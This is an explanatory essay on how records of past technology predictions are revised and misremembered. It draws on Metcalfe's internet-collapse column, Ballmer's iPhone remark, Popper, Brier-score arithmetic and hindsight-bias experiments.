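# How records of past technology predictions are revised, and what that does to learning

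## What it means to revise the record of a prediction

Revising the record of a prediction means changing the account of what someone predicted after they predicted it. Once the predicted date has passed, a forecaster may explain that the prediction was never meant literally, that it covered less than people supposed, or that it described a possibility rather than an expectation. Sometimes the explanation is true. Whether it is true matters to anyone trying to learn from old forecasts or decide how far to trust a claim about when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, because a forecaster's past record is one of the few things an outsider can check.

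Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard and founded the company 3Com, left an unusually full record of one prediction. In his column in the trade weekly InfoWorld of 4 December 1995, he wrote that the internet "will soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University preserves the sentence in its database of early internet predictions. At a web conference in Boston that month, Metcalfe promised to eat the column if he was wrong. The internet did not collapse in 1996, and he ate the column.

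Accounts disagree about when Metcalfe ate his column. Scientific American's *Use It Better* gives 1999, and the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse* gives January 1997. The correct date is Thursday 10 April 1997. The Sixth International World Wide Web Conference's *Schedule of Events* (1997) lists Metcalfe as closing that day's programme in Santa Clara, California, and the scene is described in a Reuters report of the same date, forwarded to a mailing list by MacMullen (1997) in *Bob gets his just desserts*. The 1999 date may come from the eighth conference in the series, which Metcalfe also closed, in Toronto in May 1999. At the 1997 conference, he first argued that the year's outages should spare him. The audience shouted him down, and booed when he offered to eat a cake iced to look like the column instead. He then tore up the page, blended it with some liquid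 and finished the bowl.

Four days later, in *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told a mailing list of network engineers "I was wrong", and in the same message "I stand by my story". He never withdrew the column, so the original prediction stayed on the record. He also gave a later collection of his journalism, reviewed in MIT Technology Review's *Internet Collapses and Other InfoWorld Punditry* (2000), a title that drew attention to the failed prediction. In an email quoted in The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015), he wrote "Best publicity stunt I ever did". The episode did him no harm, so his candour is a poor guide to what forecasters do when an admission would hurt them. His account of what he had predicted also changed considerably, both before and after he ate the column.

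### Claims, scenarios, targets and promises

A dated claim is a statement that something will happen by a stated time, specific enough to check. A scenario is a course of events that its author presents as possible or plausible, with or without a probability. A target is a result that a person or organisation says it is working towards. A promise is a commitment to someone else, who may then hold the speaker to it. All four can be worded almost identically, as the example of an imaginary fusion company shows.

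| Kind | Wording | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dated claim | "A fusion plant will be supplying the grid by the end of 2035." | The date comes and no plant is supplying the grid. |
| Scenario | "Suppose a fusion plant is supplying the grid by the end of 2035." | The steps leading there were impossible or did not fit together. The lack of a plant in 2035 does not refute it. |
| Target | "We aim to have a fusion plant supplying the grid by the end of 2035." | The plant is late. Whether the company ever believed the date is a separate matter. |
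| Promise | "You have our word that a fusion plant will be supplying the grid by the end of 2035." | The plant is late, and the customer has a grievance even if the company honestly did its best. |

After a miss, the easiest revision is to recast a dated claim as a scenario, because a scenario isn't refuted when the event doesn't happen. Scenarios can still count against an author who attached probabilities to them. Someone who gives 70% to scenarios that come about one time in ten is predicting badly. A missed target isn't always a failed prediction, since managers often set dates they expect to miss, to keep people working. But a manager who adds "and we are confident we will make it" has made a dated claim as well. Metcalfe made a dated claim and a promise that applied if it failed. The claim did fail, so he had to keep the promise.

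*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, advises governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to structure scenarios, not as point estimates. AGI here means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The advice is sensible for planners, who have to prepare for things that may never happen. But if a forecaster named a year, using the forecast this way does not change what the forecaster claimed.

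### How anyone can tell whether a prediction came true

Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that define what outcome makes a prediction true or false. Good criteria specify the quantity, the threshold, the deadline, the source of the figures and who decides doubtful cases. Metcalfe's column set a deadline but no threshold for a collapse. *Keynote Speaker*, the Sixth International World Wide Web Conference's announcement of his talk, records that he had promised to eat the column if "in his judgement" no collapse had occurred. He had made himself the judge, although a thousand people in a hall ended up deciding instead.

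A forecaster who says only that "human-level AI" will arrive by some year can decide later what the term meant. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newspaper might well describe these two outcomes in the same words, though their median dates are 69 years apart.

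Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of fifty claims that a well-calibrated forecaster makes at 80%, about forty come true. The Brier score is a standard measure of the gap between probabilities and outcomes. A single claim cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and a claim with no probability cannot be counted, so we can learn from Metcalfe's column that he was wrong but not how overconfident he was. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the weaknesses of AGI forecasting. With so few resolved forecasts, reclassifying even a handful of misses could change who appears to have been right.

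### Four kinds of revision

The crudest way to revise the record of a prediction is to change the text by deleting the page, altering the date, or republishing the piece without the failed line. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can prove the change. Metcalfe didn't do this, and he could hardly have done so, because his column was printed and sent to several hundred thousand readers.

Reinterpretation here means keeping the words of a past prediction but giving them a new meaning once the outcome is known, so that the prediction no longer counts as wrong. In 1998 Metcalfe told the South China Morning Post that he had predicted the internet "would slow down and break down occasionally" in 1996, and it did both. He conceded that he had gone too far with the more extreme version, but on his new account the core of the forecast had been right. His earlier offer to eat newsprint if he was wrong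 suggests that he had originally predicted something worse than occasional breakdowns.

A forecaster can also keep a claim but change what counts as its outcome, so that some event satisfies it. In June 1996 an engineer at the internet provider Netcom mistyped a router command, and 400,000 customers lost service for 13 hours. Metcalfe (1996), in *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse*, borrowed the threshold American regulators used for reporting telephone outages and proposed that whenever more than 50,000 people lost access for more than an hour, "let's call it an Internet collapse". He put the Netcom outage at 5.2 million lost user-hours, which he called 5.2 megalapses, and by his standard the internet had already collapsed. "You are moving the goalpost", replied Per Gregers Bilse, who ran network operations at the European provider EUnet. In a later message, quoted by England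 (1996) on an engineers' list, Bilse noted that by this definition the internet would have died whenever 100,000 people got no response from IBM's web servers. Metcalfe stopped short of claiming victory. He reported another engineer's calculation that the outage had affected far fewer than 1% of the internet's 60 million users, conceded that "He has a point", and said much bigger collapses could still come.

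People can misremember a prediction without any motive to distort it. Farber (2018), on a mailing list he ran, recalled that Metcalfe had predicted in 1995 that the internet would completely collapse two years later, and had eaten his hat. A correspondent, Wendy Grossman, offered a correction "to be strictly factual", writing that Metcalfe had said brownouts would begin before the end of the year. Both were wrong. Farber's version made the forecast later and Grossman's made it milder, though neither had anything to gain. Forecasters also misremember their own forecasts, and hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable once it is known, makes their memories more flattering. A false account of an old prediction is therefore not, by itself, evidence of dishonesty.

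### Updating and fair clarification

Updating a prediction means issuing a new forecast on new evidence while leaving the old one on record as it was made, so it does not revise the record. IT World Canada (1999) reported that Metcalfe said in Toronto that year that the great outage he had predicted for 1996 would come in 2000, and that he had been off by a factor of ten the first time. That factor is about right, since the largest outage he counted in 1996, at America Online in August, came to 118 million lost user-hours, and his forecast by then had been a billion. His new prediction has the form of an update because the old one still counted as a miss and the new date could be checked, though he offered little new evidence for that date and declined to stake another column on it.

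Defending one's reasoning does not alter the record either. The technology columnist David Pogue wrote in 2006 that Apple would "probably never" bring out a phone, because he thought Steve Jobs would not let a network operator control the design. He later wrote in Scientific American, "My prediction was wrong—but my thinking was right". He had not foreseen that an operator would give up that control in exchange for exclusive rights. Readers may doubt that his thinking was right when it missed the decisive step, but he still marked the prediction wrong and gave them enough information to argue with him.

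Fair clarification makes a vague statement more exact without moving it towards the outcome. By September 1996, for example, Metcalfe was predicting a "gigalapse", an outage of a billion lost user-hours, before the end of the year. Newsweek printed the figure at the time, in an article excerpted in WIRED's *The Man Who Discovered Network Effects Isn't Sorry* (2023). A billion is 20,000 times the threshold he had proposed in July. With some 60 million people online, all of them would have had to lose access for nearly 17 hours to reach it. He had made his forecast checkable and hard to satisfy with more than three months still to run, and he had to eat the column because no outage reached that number.

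### Three tests

Few cases are so clear, and a speaker who says "I only ever meant X" may be clarifying the prediction or reinterpreting it. Three questions help to tell which, and they apply equally to predictions that a technology will succeed and predictions that it will fail, such as Metcalfe's in 1995.

1. Did the speaker document the narrower meaning before the outcome was known?
2. Would the speaker have accepted credit on the broad reading, had it come true?
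3. Did the audience act on the broad reading without the speaker correcting them?

In Toronto, for example, Metcalfe said he had never claimed the internet would go away, only that there would be a devastating outage. Newsweek had printed this narrower meaning before the prediction came due, but nine months after he made it. His original column, extracts of which Elon University holds, also said that the internet's growth would stop and that most of the people who had tried it would turn out to have gone back to watching television. That describes a dying market, which is much more than an outage. When Garfinkel (1997) asked him what a collapse was, he answered that he had been thinking of the 1965 power blackout from the start. He may have been, but the interview appeared in February 1997, after the year the prediction covered.

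The evidence on whether Metcalfe would have taken credit for a commercial slump is indirect, because the slump did not happen. The best evidence is what he was willing to count toward his prediction while the outcome was still open. In a March 1996 column, circulated by Khare (1996) in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*, Metcalfe asked "where is my collapse?" and looked for it in market research. An analyst expected a fifth of large companies' commercial websites to stop growing or close that year. Metcalfe wrote that this was not his picture of catastrophic collapse, "but close". Since he was willing to count closing websites in March, he would surely have taken credit for a commercial slump in December.

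General readers got the broad version of the prediction from Metcalfe himself. In May 1996, *Metcalfe strikes again!* (Dillon, 1996) passed on a summary of a US News article that quoted him as saying "The Internet is about to collapse". Newsweek set the billion-hour figure beside a picture of dead email and falling share prices. It is harder to establish whether anyone acted on the prediction. Engineers argued with him, and in April 1997 he apologised to those he had "over excited", but these are reactions rather than decisions, so they are weak evidence on the third question.

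The answers need to be weighed together, because a company can document a narrow definition in a footnote while using the broad one in its headline. It would then pass on documentation and fail on the other two counts. A revision can also be fair without any early document, since nobody foresees every ambiguity, but readers then have to take the speaker's word for it. The Toronto explanation is partly fair, because Metcalfe did predict a devastating outage, though he had predicted more than that. The Hong Kong version is less fair. In the column he ate, Metcalfe had described the internet as already "intermittently overloaded". Slowdowns and occasional breakdowns were part of his account of 1995, and he forecast a collapse for 1996.

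## How a revised record misleads: the theory

Metcalfe made one famous prediction, and anyone who doubted his later accounts of it could look up the original column. Revising a long record is more harmful, because readers see a total and rarely check the entries behind it.

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 dated claims and gives each a probability of 80%. Only ten come true, where good calibration would have meant about 16. Each hit contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the Brier score and each miss contributes (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so the average is

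(10 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.34.

The forecaster did worse on these questions than someone with no knowledge who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

The forecaster then explains that six of the ten misses were figurative, and people stop counting them. Ten hits and four misses remain, a hit rate of 71%, and the score becomes

(10 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 14 = 0.21.

The forecaster now appears to beat the person who always says 50%. Dropping five misses would have been enough, since that gives 0.24.

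Turning misses into hits improves the record even more. Metcalfe's new definition of a collapse would have let him count the Netcom outage as a hit. If our forecaster finds a similar event for each of the six misses, the record becomes 16 out of 20, which matches the 80% the forecaster claimed and gives a score of 0.16.

The six claims may have been figurative. A fair reader can allow for this by applying the same rule to the hits, since whether wording is figurative doesn't depend on whether the event happened. If the rule also removes six of the ten hits, four hits and four misses remain, so the hit rate is still 50% and the score is still 0.34. Dropping claims is therefore harmless if hits and misses are removed at the same rate. But forecasters seldom disown a success, so it helps to ask whether the speaker would have accepted credit on the broad reading.

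### The general formula

Let p be the true hit rate and s the probability that a miss stays on the record, and assume that every hit stays. Out of N claims, the record keeps pN hits and, on average, s(1 − p)N misses. The hit rate a reader sees, q, is therefore

q = p / (p + s(1 − p)).

In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 0.4, so q is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If s is 1, the reader sees the true rate. As s approaches zero, q approaches 100% for any forecaster with at least one hit. The filter multiplies the true odds (hits divided by misses) by 1/s, which is 2.5 here.

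Solving for p gives

p = sq / (sq + 1 − q).

A reader can use this to correct for the filter only if they know s, because otherwise they have one equation with two unknowns. The table shows some of the histories that would leave the same ten hits and four misses visible.

| Share of misses kept (s) | Original record | True hit rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| 50% | 10 of 18 | 56% |
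| 40% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 of 50 | 20% |

The reader can conclude only that the true rate is no higher than 71%. A longer record does not help, because a thousand surviving claims would give a precise estimate of q but leave s unknown. The reader needs evidence from outside the record, such as a full list of the claims that someone compiled before the outcomes were known.

The engineer Dan Luu graded old predictions by well-known futurists. He noticed that the weak forecasters often picked out a few of their claims that had come true, or that sounded roughly like something that had, and used them to promote their next predictions. This is a filter with a small s, and it doesn't require changing the wording of any prediction.

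Lists of failed predictions filter the record in the opposite direction. If every miss stays and a hit stays with probability h, the visible rate is hp / (hp + 1 − p). If a list keeps all ten misses from the example but only four of the hits, the forecaster appears to be right 29% of the time, with a score of 0.47. When h is zero, as in Fortune's (2008) collection of bad iPhone predictions, the visible rate is zero for anyone who was ever wrong. Such a list proves that people made mistakes, but a sceptic can't use it to show how often, just as a promoter can't use a list of successes to show how often forecasters are right.

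### Rescue and retreat

The formula counts a miss as either on the record or off it, and doesn't specify what makes a reinterpretation illegitimate. The philosopher Karl Popper addressed that question for scientific theories in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957). He recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. Asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He argued that a confirmation counts only if the theory risked failing. Likewise, a hit in a forecaster's record is no evidence of skill if no outcome could have made it a miss.

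Popper described two ways of avoiding the risk of refutation. A soothsayer makes predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. Followers of a theory that made testable predictions can reinterpret the theory after those predictions fail, which he called a "conventionalist twist". His example was Marxism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that Marx had predicted revolution first in the most developed economies, that it had come first in relatively undeveloped ones, and that Marxists had explained this away without risking any new prediction. Popper thought such a rescue is always possible but lowers the theory's scientific standing.

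Popper did not object to every repair. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated its position, and observers found Neptune in 1846. The repair was legitimate because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. Popper's rule was that whenever a theory is rescued by a conventionalist stratagem, "we shall test it afresh" (quoted in Forrester, 2017, *Popper vs Conventionalism*). A forecaster who says "I only meant X" can do the equivalent by putting a date on X.

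A failed forecast stays wrong even if the theory behind it is later saved. The discovery of Neptune saved Newton's laws, but the earlier predicted positions of Uranus were still incorrect. Likewise, Pogue's forecast about an Apple phone was wrong, however sound his reasoning. Forecasters can reasonably retreat to a narrower claim, which may be all the evidence supports, but they are wrong to present it as what they originally predicted.

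Some speakers retreat to a weaker claim when challenged, then return to the stronger one when the challenge ends. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a stone tower to which its residents withdraw under attack. In an argument, the bailey is an exciting claim with little support, and the motte is a dull one that nobody disputes. Shackel was criticizing postmodernist philosophy, and he accused Michel Foucault of making startling statements about truth and power while defining "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements, which makes the startling statements mundane.

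The imaginary fusion company from the previous section could do the same. Its brochure promises a plant on the grid by the end of 2035. When an engineer questions the date, the company replies that it only claims fusion can produce useful power in principle. The engineer accepts this, and next year's brochure promises 2035 again. The company attracts investors with the promised date and retreats to the weaker claim when challenged. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* adds that someone who switches between versions of a claim can also accuse critics of misrepresenting it.

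In forecasting, the bold version of a claim often comes from a headline writer and the cautious one from the forecaster, so Shackel's view that a doctrine never survives this diagnosis is too confident here. To prove the charge, a critic has to show that the same speaker returned to the broad claim after giving it up.

### Distortion before the outcome

Forecasters can also distort their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed the incentives in 2006, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) restates the theory in a simpler model. According to the theory, wanting a reputation for accuracy can make a forecaster less accurate.

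Suppose the public consensus is that an invention will arrive in 2050, while a forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2040. An employer who expects honesty can work backwards from 2040 to the private evidence of 2030, and will later judge the forecaster by how close 2030 was to the actual arrival date. Because the forecaster expects the invention in about 2040, they expect their evidence to look about ten years off. They can avoid this by announcing 2045, which leads the employer to infer private evidence of 2040.

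Let m be the consensus, y the private evidence and w the weight that the evidence deserves, between 0 and 1. The honest forecast is m + w(y − m). The forecaster does better by pretending that the evidence was equal to the honest forecast and announcing m + w²(y − m), which is closer to the consensus. Employers who understand this stop taking forecasts at face value. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the forecaster can credibly tell them only the direction of the evidence, for example that it points to a date before 2050, and not its strength.

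Competition for attention, by contrast, pushes forecasters away from the consensus. If the most accurate forecaster takes most of the credit, a correct forecast earns more when fewer rivals share it, so each forecaster has a reason to exaggerate their differences from the crowd. A columnist in MSDN Magazine (2014) admitted to something similar. He had used "deliberately inflammatory language to get attention" when he predicted that the iPhone would be a historic flop. In the model, forecasters tell the truth only when the pressures towards and away from the consensus happen to balance.

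Laboratory evidence gives some support to the reputational part of the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand. The theory predicts this, because repeating a weak consensus does less to protect a forecaster's reputation. The experiment also produced two results that standard theory had not predicted.

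The economist Robin Hanson doubts a more basic assumption of the model, that audiences want to find out who is well informed. In *Tetlock Wisdom*, he suspects that they mostly want to associate with impressive people and don't much mind if the forecasts are slippery. If he is right, the penalty for a wrong forecast is smaller than in the model, and forecasters have more reason to exaggerate.

The model also represents a forecast as a number, which nobody can reinterpret later the way they can a forecast made in words. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that high-status pundits had mastered the art of "appearing to go out on a limb", using vivid language but giving no conditions, time frame or likelihood. A forecaster who can rely on reinterpretation therefore need not choose between boldness and safety, because a striking forecast wins attention now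 and can be given a milder reading if it fails.

### Steve Ballmer and the iPhone

People sometimes word predictions vaguely without meaning to avoid being proved wrong. In a USA Today interview published in April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer said, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share." He added that Apple might make a lot of money, but that of the 1.3 billion phones sold, he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60% to 80% than in the 2% or 3% that Apple might get.

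Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss Ballmer's remark in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. According to Shortform's summary, they point out that he did not specify what he meant by "significant" or which market he meant. He looks ridiculous if the measure is the iPhone's 42% share of the American smartphone market, but less so if it is the iPhone's share of all mobile phones sold worldwide, which was only about 6%. According to Lifeclub's summary, the worldwide figure comes from industry data for the third quarter of 2013.

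An honest judge could therefore reach several verdicts. On American smartphones, Ballmer was badly wrong. If "significant" means a tenth of all phones, he was right as of 2013. If his forecast was 2% or 3%, he was too low by half or more. In a market of 1.3 billion phones, that forecast meant 26 to 39 million iPhones a year, while 6% would be 78 million. He also said "might" and gave no deadline, so judging him in another year could give a different answer. The best verdict is that nobody can score the remark as it stands, although his figure for Apple's share was clearly too low by 2013.

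Ballmer's reference to 1.3 billion phones in the interview shows that he did not invent the worldwide reading later as an excuse. He made the concession about money in the same interview. Some reports left out both. TechRadar's *Ballmer* quoted him in full, but under a headline about a "massive flop", and The Register's *Ballmer* (2007) said he had "not quite" called the iPhone a bust.

Ballmer himself later adopted a harsher version of his forecast. In an interview that MacRumors (2016) reported, he recalled saying "the iPhones will never sell". He explained that the price had been too high until Apple got it built into monthly phone bills, and said he wished he had thought of having operators subsidise phones. Yet in 2007 he had called the iPhone "a $500 subsidized item", so he already knew about subsidies, and his later explanation made the mistake look more excusable than it was.

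Tetlock's own use of the remark changed too. In a management article also called *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) present it as a wrong judgement that had serious consequences and left Microsoft no room to consider alternatives. This need not contradict the book, because a forecast can be roughly right about a share of all phones and still be a poor guide for a company deciding whether to make a phone. But a reader compiling a record of predictions would count the remark as a miss after seeing only the article, and might leave it out after seeing only the book.

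Vague probabilities cause the same trouble. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Tetlock and Gardner, The Wall Street Journal, 2015) describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent had in mind about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. If no invasion came, the same sentence would have a Brier score of 0.04 when read as 20% and 0.64 when read as 80%.

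### What loose prediction is good for

Demanding a date and a probability for every statement about the future would have drawbacks. People need to explore ideas before they know how to test them. Popper accepted this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his view, Copernicus's sun-centred universe at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it, and became scientific when later astronomers found ways to test it. A loose prediction can also give people something to work towards, and let companies that depend on each other plan for the same future.

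Luu offers some evidence that vague predictions can still be insightful. He found the time frames in early Microsoft leaders' predictions too vague to score, but thought the leaders had been uncannily good at seeing which technologies would matter. That is one reader's impression, and Luu warns that he chose his successful predictors from memory, which may have biased the selection. He also recalls that chip companies raced to beat the industry's published roadmap and for a while consistently did so. The roadmap motivated and coordinated people, but it was a precise prediction, and companies could race against it because it set out a definite rate of progress.

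So exploration sometimes needs loose language, while motivation and coordination may work better without it. Even when a prediction serves a useful purpose, the speaker shouldn't count it as a forecast if it comes true and as inspiration if it fails. The purpose also doesn't help people who relied on the date. If the fusion company named 2035 to encourage its engineers, it should have told the investors so before they paid.

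## Experiments on how people remember their own forecasts

Steve Ballmer remembered his iPhone forecast as worse than it had been, but experiments suggest that people usually remember their forecasts as better than they were, even in private and with nothing to gain. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called hindsight bias, since the 1970s, mostly by asking people for probabilities, because a change in a number is easy to measure.

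*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, describes two main experimental designs. In the memory design, people estimate how likely an event is, learn what happened, and then try to recall their estimate. The bias is the difference between the original estimate and the recalled one. This design resembles a forecaster looking back at an old prediction. In the hypothetical design, one group makes an estimate without knowing the outcome, while another group knows it and tries to answer as if they did not. The bias is the difference between the two groups' estimates. This design is closer to a reader judging someone else's prediction.

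### Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow

In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to give a probability, from 0% to 100%, for each of fifteen possible events on the trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Students did the same for Nixon's visit to Moscow that May. The researchers did not say they would return. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students to reproduce their original probabilities. Anyone who had forgotten a number was to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they thought had happened, and often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers. Just under 120 people completed both rounds. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a technical report that became a journal article in 1975, describes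 the experiment.

About two-thirds of the students tended to remember their forecasts as closer to what they believed had happened than they really were. The effect came mainly from events they thought had occurred, for which about three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they thought had not occurred, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be due to chance.

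Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered values. On those lines, an event that a student originally put at 40% was remembered as 69% if the student thought it had happened and as 32% if not. Forgetting alone would not produce this gap. When the researchers pooled the events regardless of outcome, 40% was remembered as 44%, a slight drift towards the middle of the scale.

Most of the students' surprises also disappeared when they recalled their forecasts. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened.

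Another 64 students, who had missed the first round, gave the probabilities they thought they would have given. Their answers leaned towards the outcomes about as often as the recollections of students who had made real predictions, so writing down a forecast did little to prevent this bias once people could no longer see what they had written.

The weaker effect for events that did not happen matters for technology forecasts, because a missed deadline means that a predicted event did not happen. A sceptic who said that a machine would never do something, and then saw it done, would be more prone to misremember the forecast than an optimist whose predicted date passed without the event. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may hardly notice reports that something did not occur. They added that Nixon's trips had been notable for what did not happen, so the difference may partly reflect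 their choice of events.

### Estimating as if one did not know

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) used events that the participants knew nothing about. For one event, students read a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read it without an ending, and others read it with one of four endings added at random, so most of this second group learned something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

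In Fischhoff's experiment, students who read no ending gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read no ending gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one, people who had read an ending rated it as more likely than those who hadn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

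That increase could be reasonable, since an army's victory is some evidence that it was strong. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they had not. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Guesses about an ending were 8.7 points higher among those who had read it than among those who had not. People who think in hindsight that anyone could have seen a prediction's failure coming may therefore be making the same mistake as a forecaster who claims to have seen it.

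What students believed about the outcome also changed which facts they thought were important. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. So a forecaster who explains years later why a technology failed may sincerely but wrongly remember having recognized how important the decisive factor was.

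### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew the outcome and those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results nearly agree, since a difference of 0.39 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

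In both analyses, questions about almanac facts, such as the distance between two cities, produced unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events, which are what forecasts are about.

An average of published studies can mislead for the same reason as a forecaster's filtered record, because researchers may not publish their failures. Guilbault and colleagues included 12 unpublished studies, which reduces this problem. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the "as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, whose attempt failed in 2025, concluded that the original had low replicability. Two failures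 don't disprove hindsight bias, which has appeared in many other experiments, but its size in any particular setting is less certain than that narrow interval suggests.

Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but that the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs separate hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the event ("I knew it would happen").

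An engineer at the imaginary fusion company wrote in 2030 that there was an 80% chance of a plant on the grid by the end of 2035, but no plant was built. If she now recalls having said 60%, she can see from her 2030 note that her memory is distorted. She might instead recall the 80% correctly but decide that the project's materials doomed it from the start, or believe that she privately knew it would fail, whatever she wrote. She can't settle either belief from the note, though it gives her a reason to doubt the second. Roese and Vohs warn that the evidence for separating these components is still sparse.

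The components also have different causes. A neat causal story makes an outcome seem inevitable, while self-esteem mainly affects foreseeability, which it can raise or lower. Bystanders like to claim that they saw a result coming. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. But people who were in control when something went wrong tend to say that they could not have seen it coming, which relieves them of blame. The engineer might therefore remember a modest forecast and also insist that nobody could have predicted the failure, because each claim makes her look better, even though the two are hard to reconcile.

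### Founders who gave up

The test that comes closest to covering people who make claims about technology involved founders of American businesses of all kinds. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, used a survey that followed people while they were trying to start a business. At the first interview, the founders estimated the chance that the business would be operating five years later. Interviewers called back up to three times and asked founders who had given up what the chance had been, when they first got involved, that the start-up would become an operating business.

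The 198 founders who answered both questions had originally put their chances at an average of 77%, but later recalled an average of 59%. The median fell from 80% to 50%. About four-fifths of the errors were downward. The correlation between the stated and recalled figures was 0.15, so a founder's memory was almost no guide to the original forecast.

A change of this size would make a forecaster's score look much better, even if the claim stays in the record. A 77% forecast of something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.59, but if the forecaster remembers it as 59%, the score appears to be 0.35.

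The two questions differed, but the most obvious difference can't explain why founders gave lower figures the second time. To be operating in five years, a business must both open and survive, while the second question asked only about opening, so a founder with a perfect memory should have given it an equal or higher figure. Two other problems are more serious. A founder asked what the probability "was" may have answered with the true odds as they now appeared, which would show a belief about how inevitable the outcome had been, not an error of memory. Some founders may also have grown more confident between getting involved and the first interview, and correctly remembered starting out with more doubt.

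The median recalled figure, exactly 50%, is another reason for caution. People often say fifty-fifty when they have no idea, so founders who had simply forgotten saying 80% would look biased. The survey included the recall question only for people who had quit. Answers from successful founders could have distinguished the two explanations, because hindsight bias should raise their recalled odds, while forgetting should lower them, as it would for founders who failed.

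Cassar and Craig found a smaller gap among founders with postgraduate education. Age, experience of running a business, and the time between interviews made no clear difference, though the shortest interval was already 11 months.

The founders could no longer learn from their original odds, whether they had forgotten or distorted them. After giving up, 86% thought another start-up of theirs would have a better chance than the last, and 39% said they would most certainly be involved in one. A single failure does not prove that 80% was too high, and Cassar and Craig had selected these founders because they failed. Several failures in a row would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but a founder would need to remember saying 80% each time to recognize it.

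### Whether the bias prevents learning

Cassar and Craig argued that biased memories would keep founders too optimistic, but they did not follow the founders into their next ventures. Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, compared hindsight bias with people's results at work. They began with a model of how the bias could do harm. Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth £100 and it rises to £120. The £20 surprise helps the investor judge how uncertain the price was. If the investor now remembers expecting £115, the surprise shrinks to £5 and the share seems much steadier than it is.

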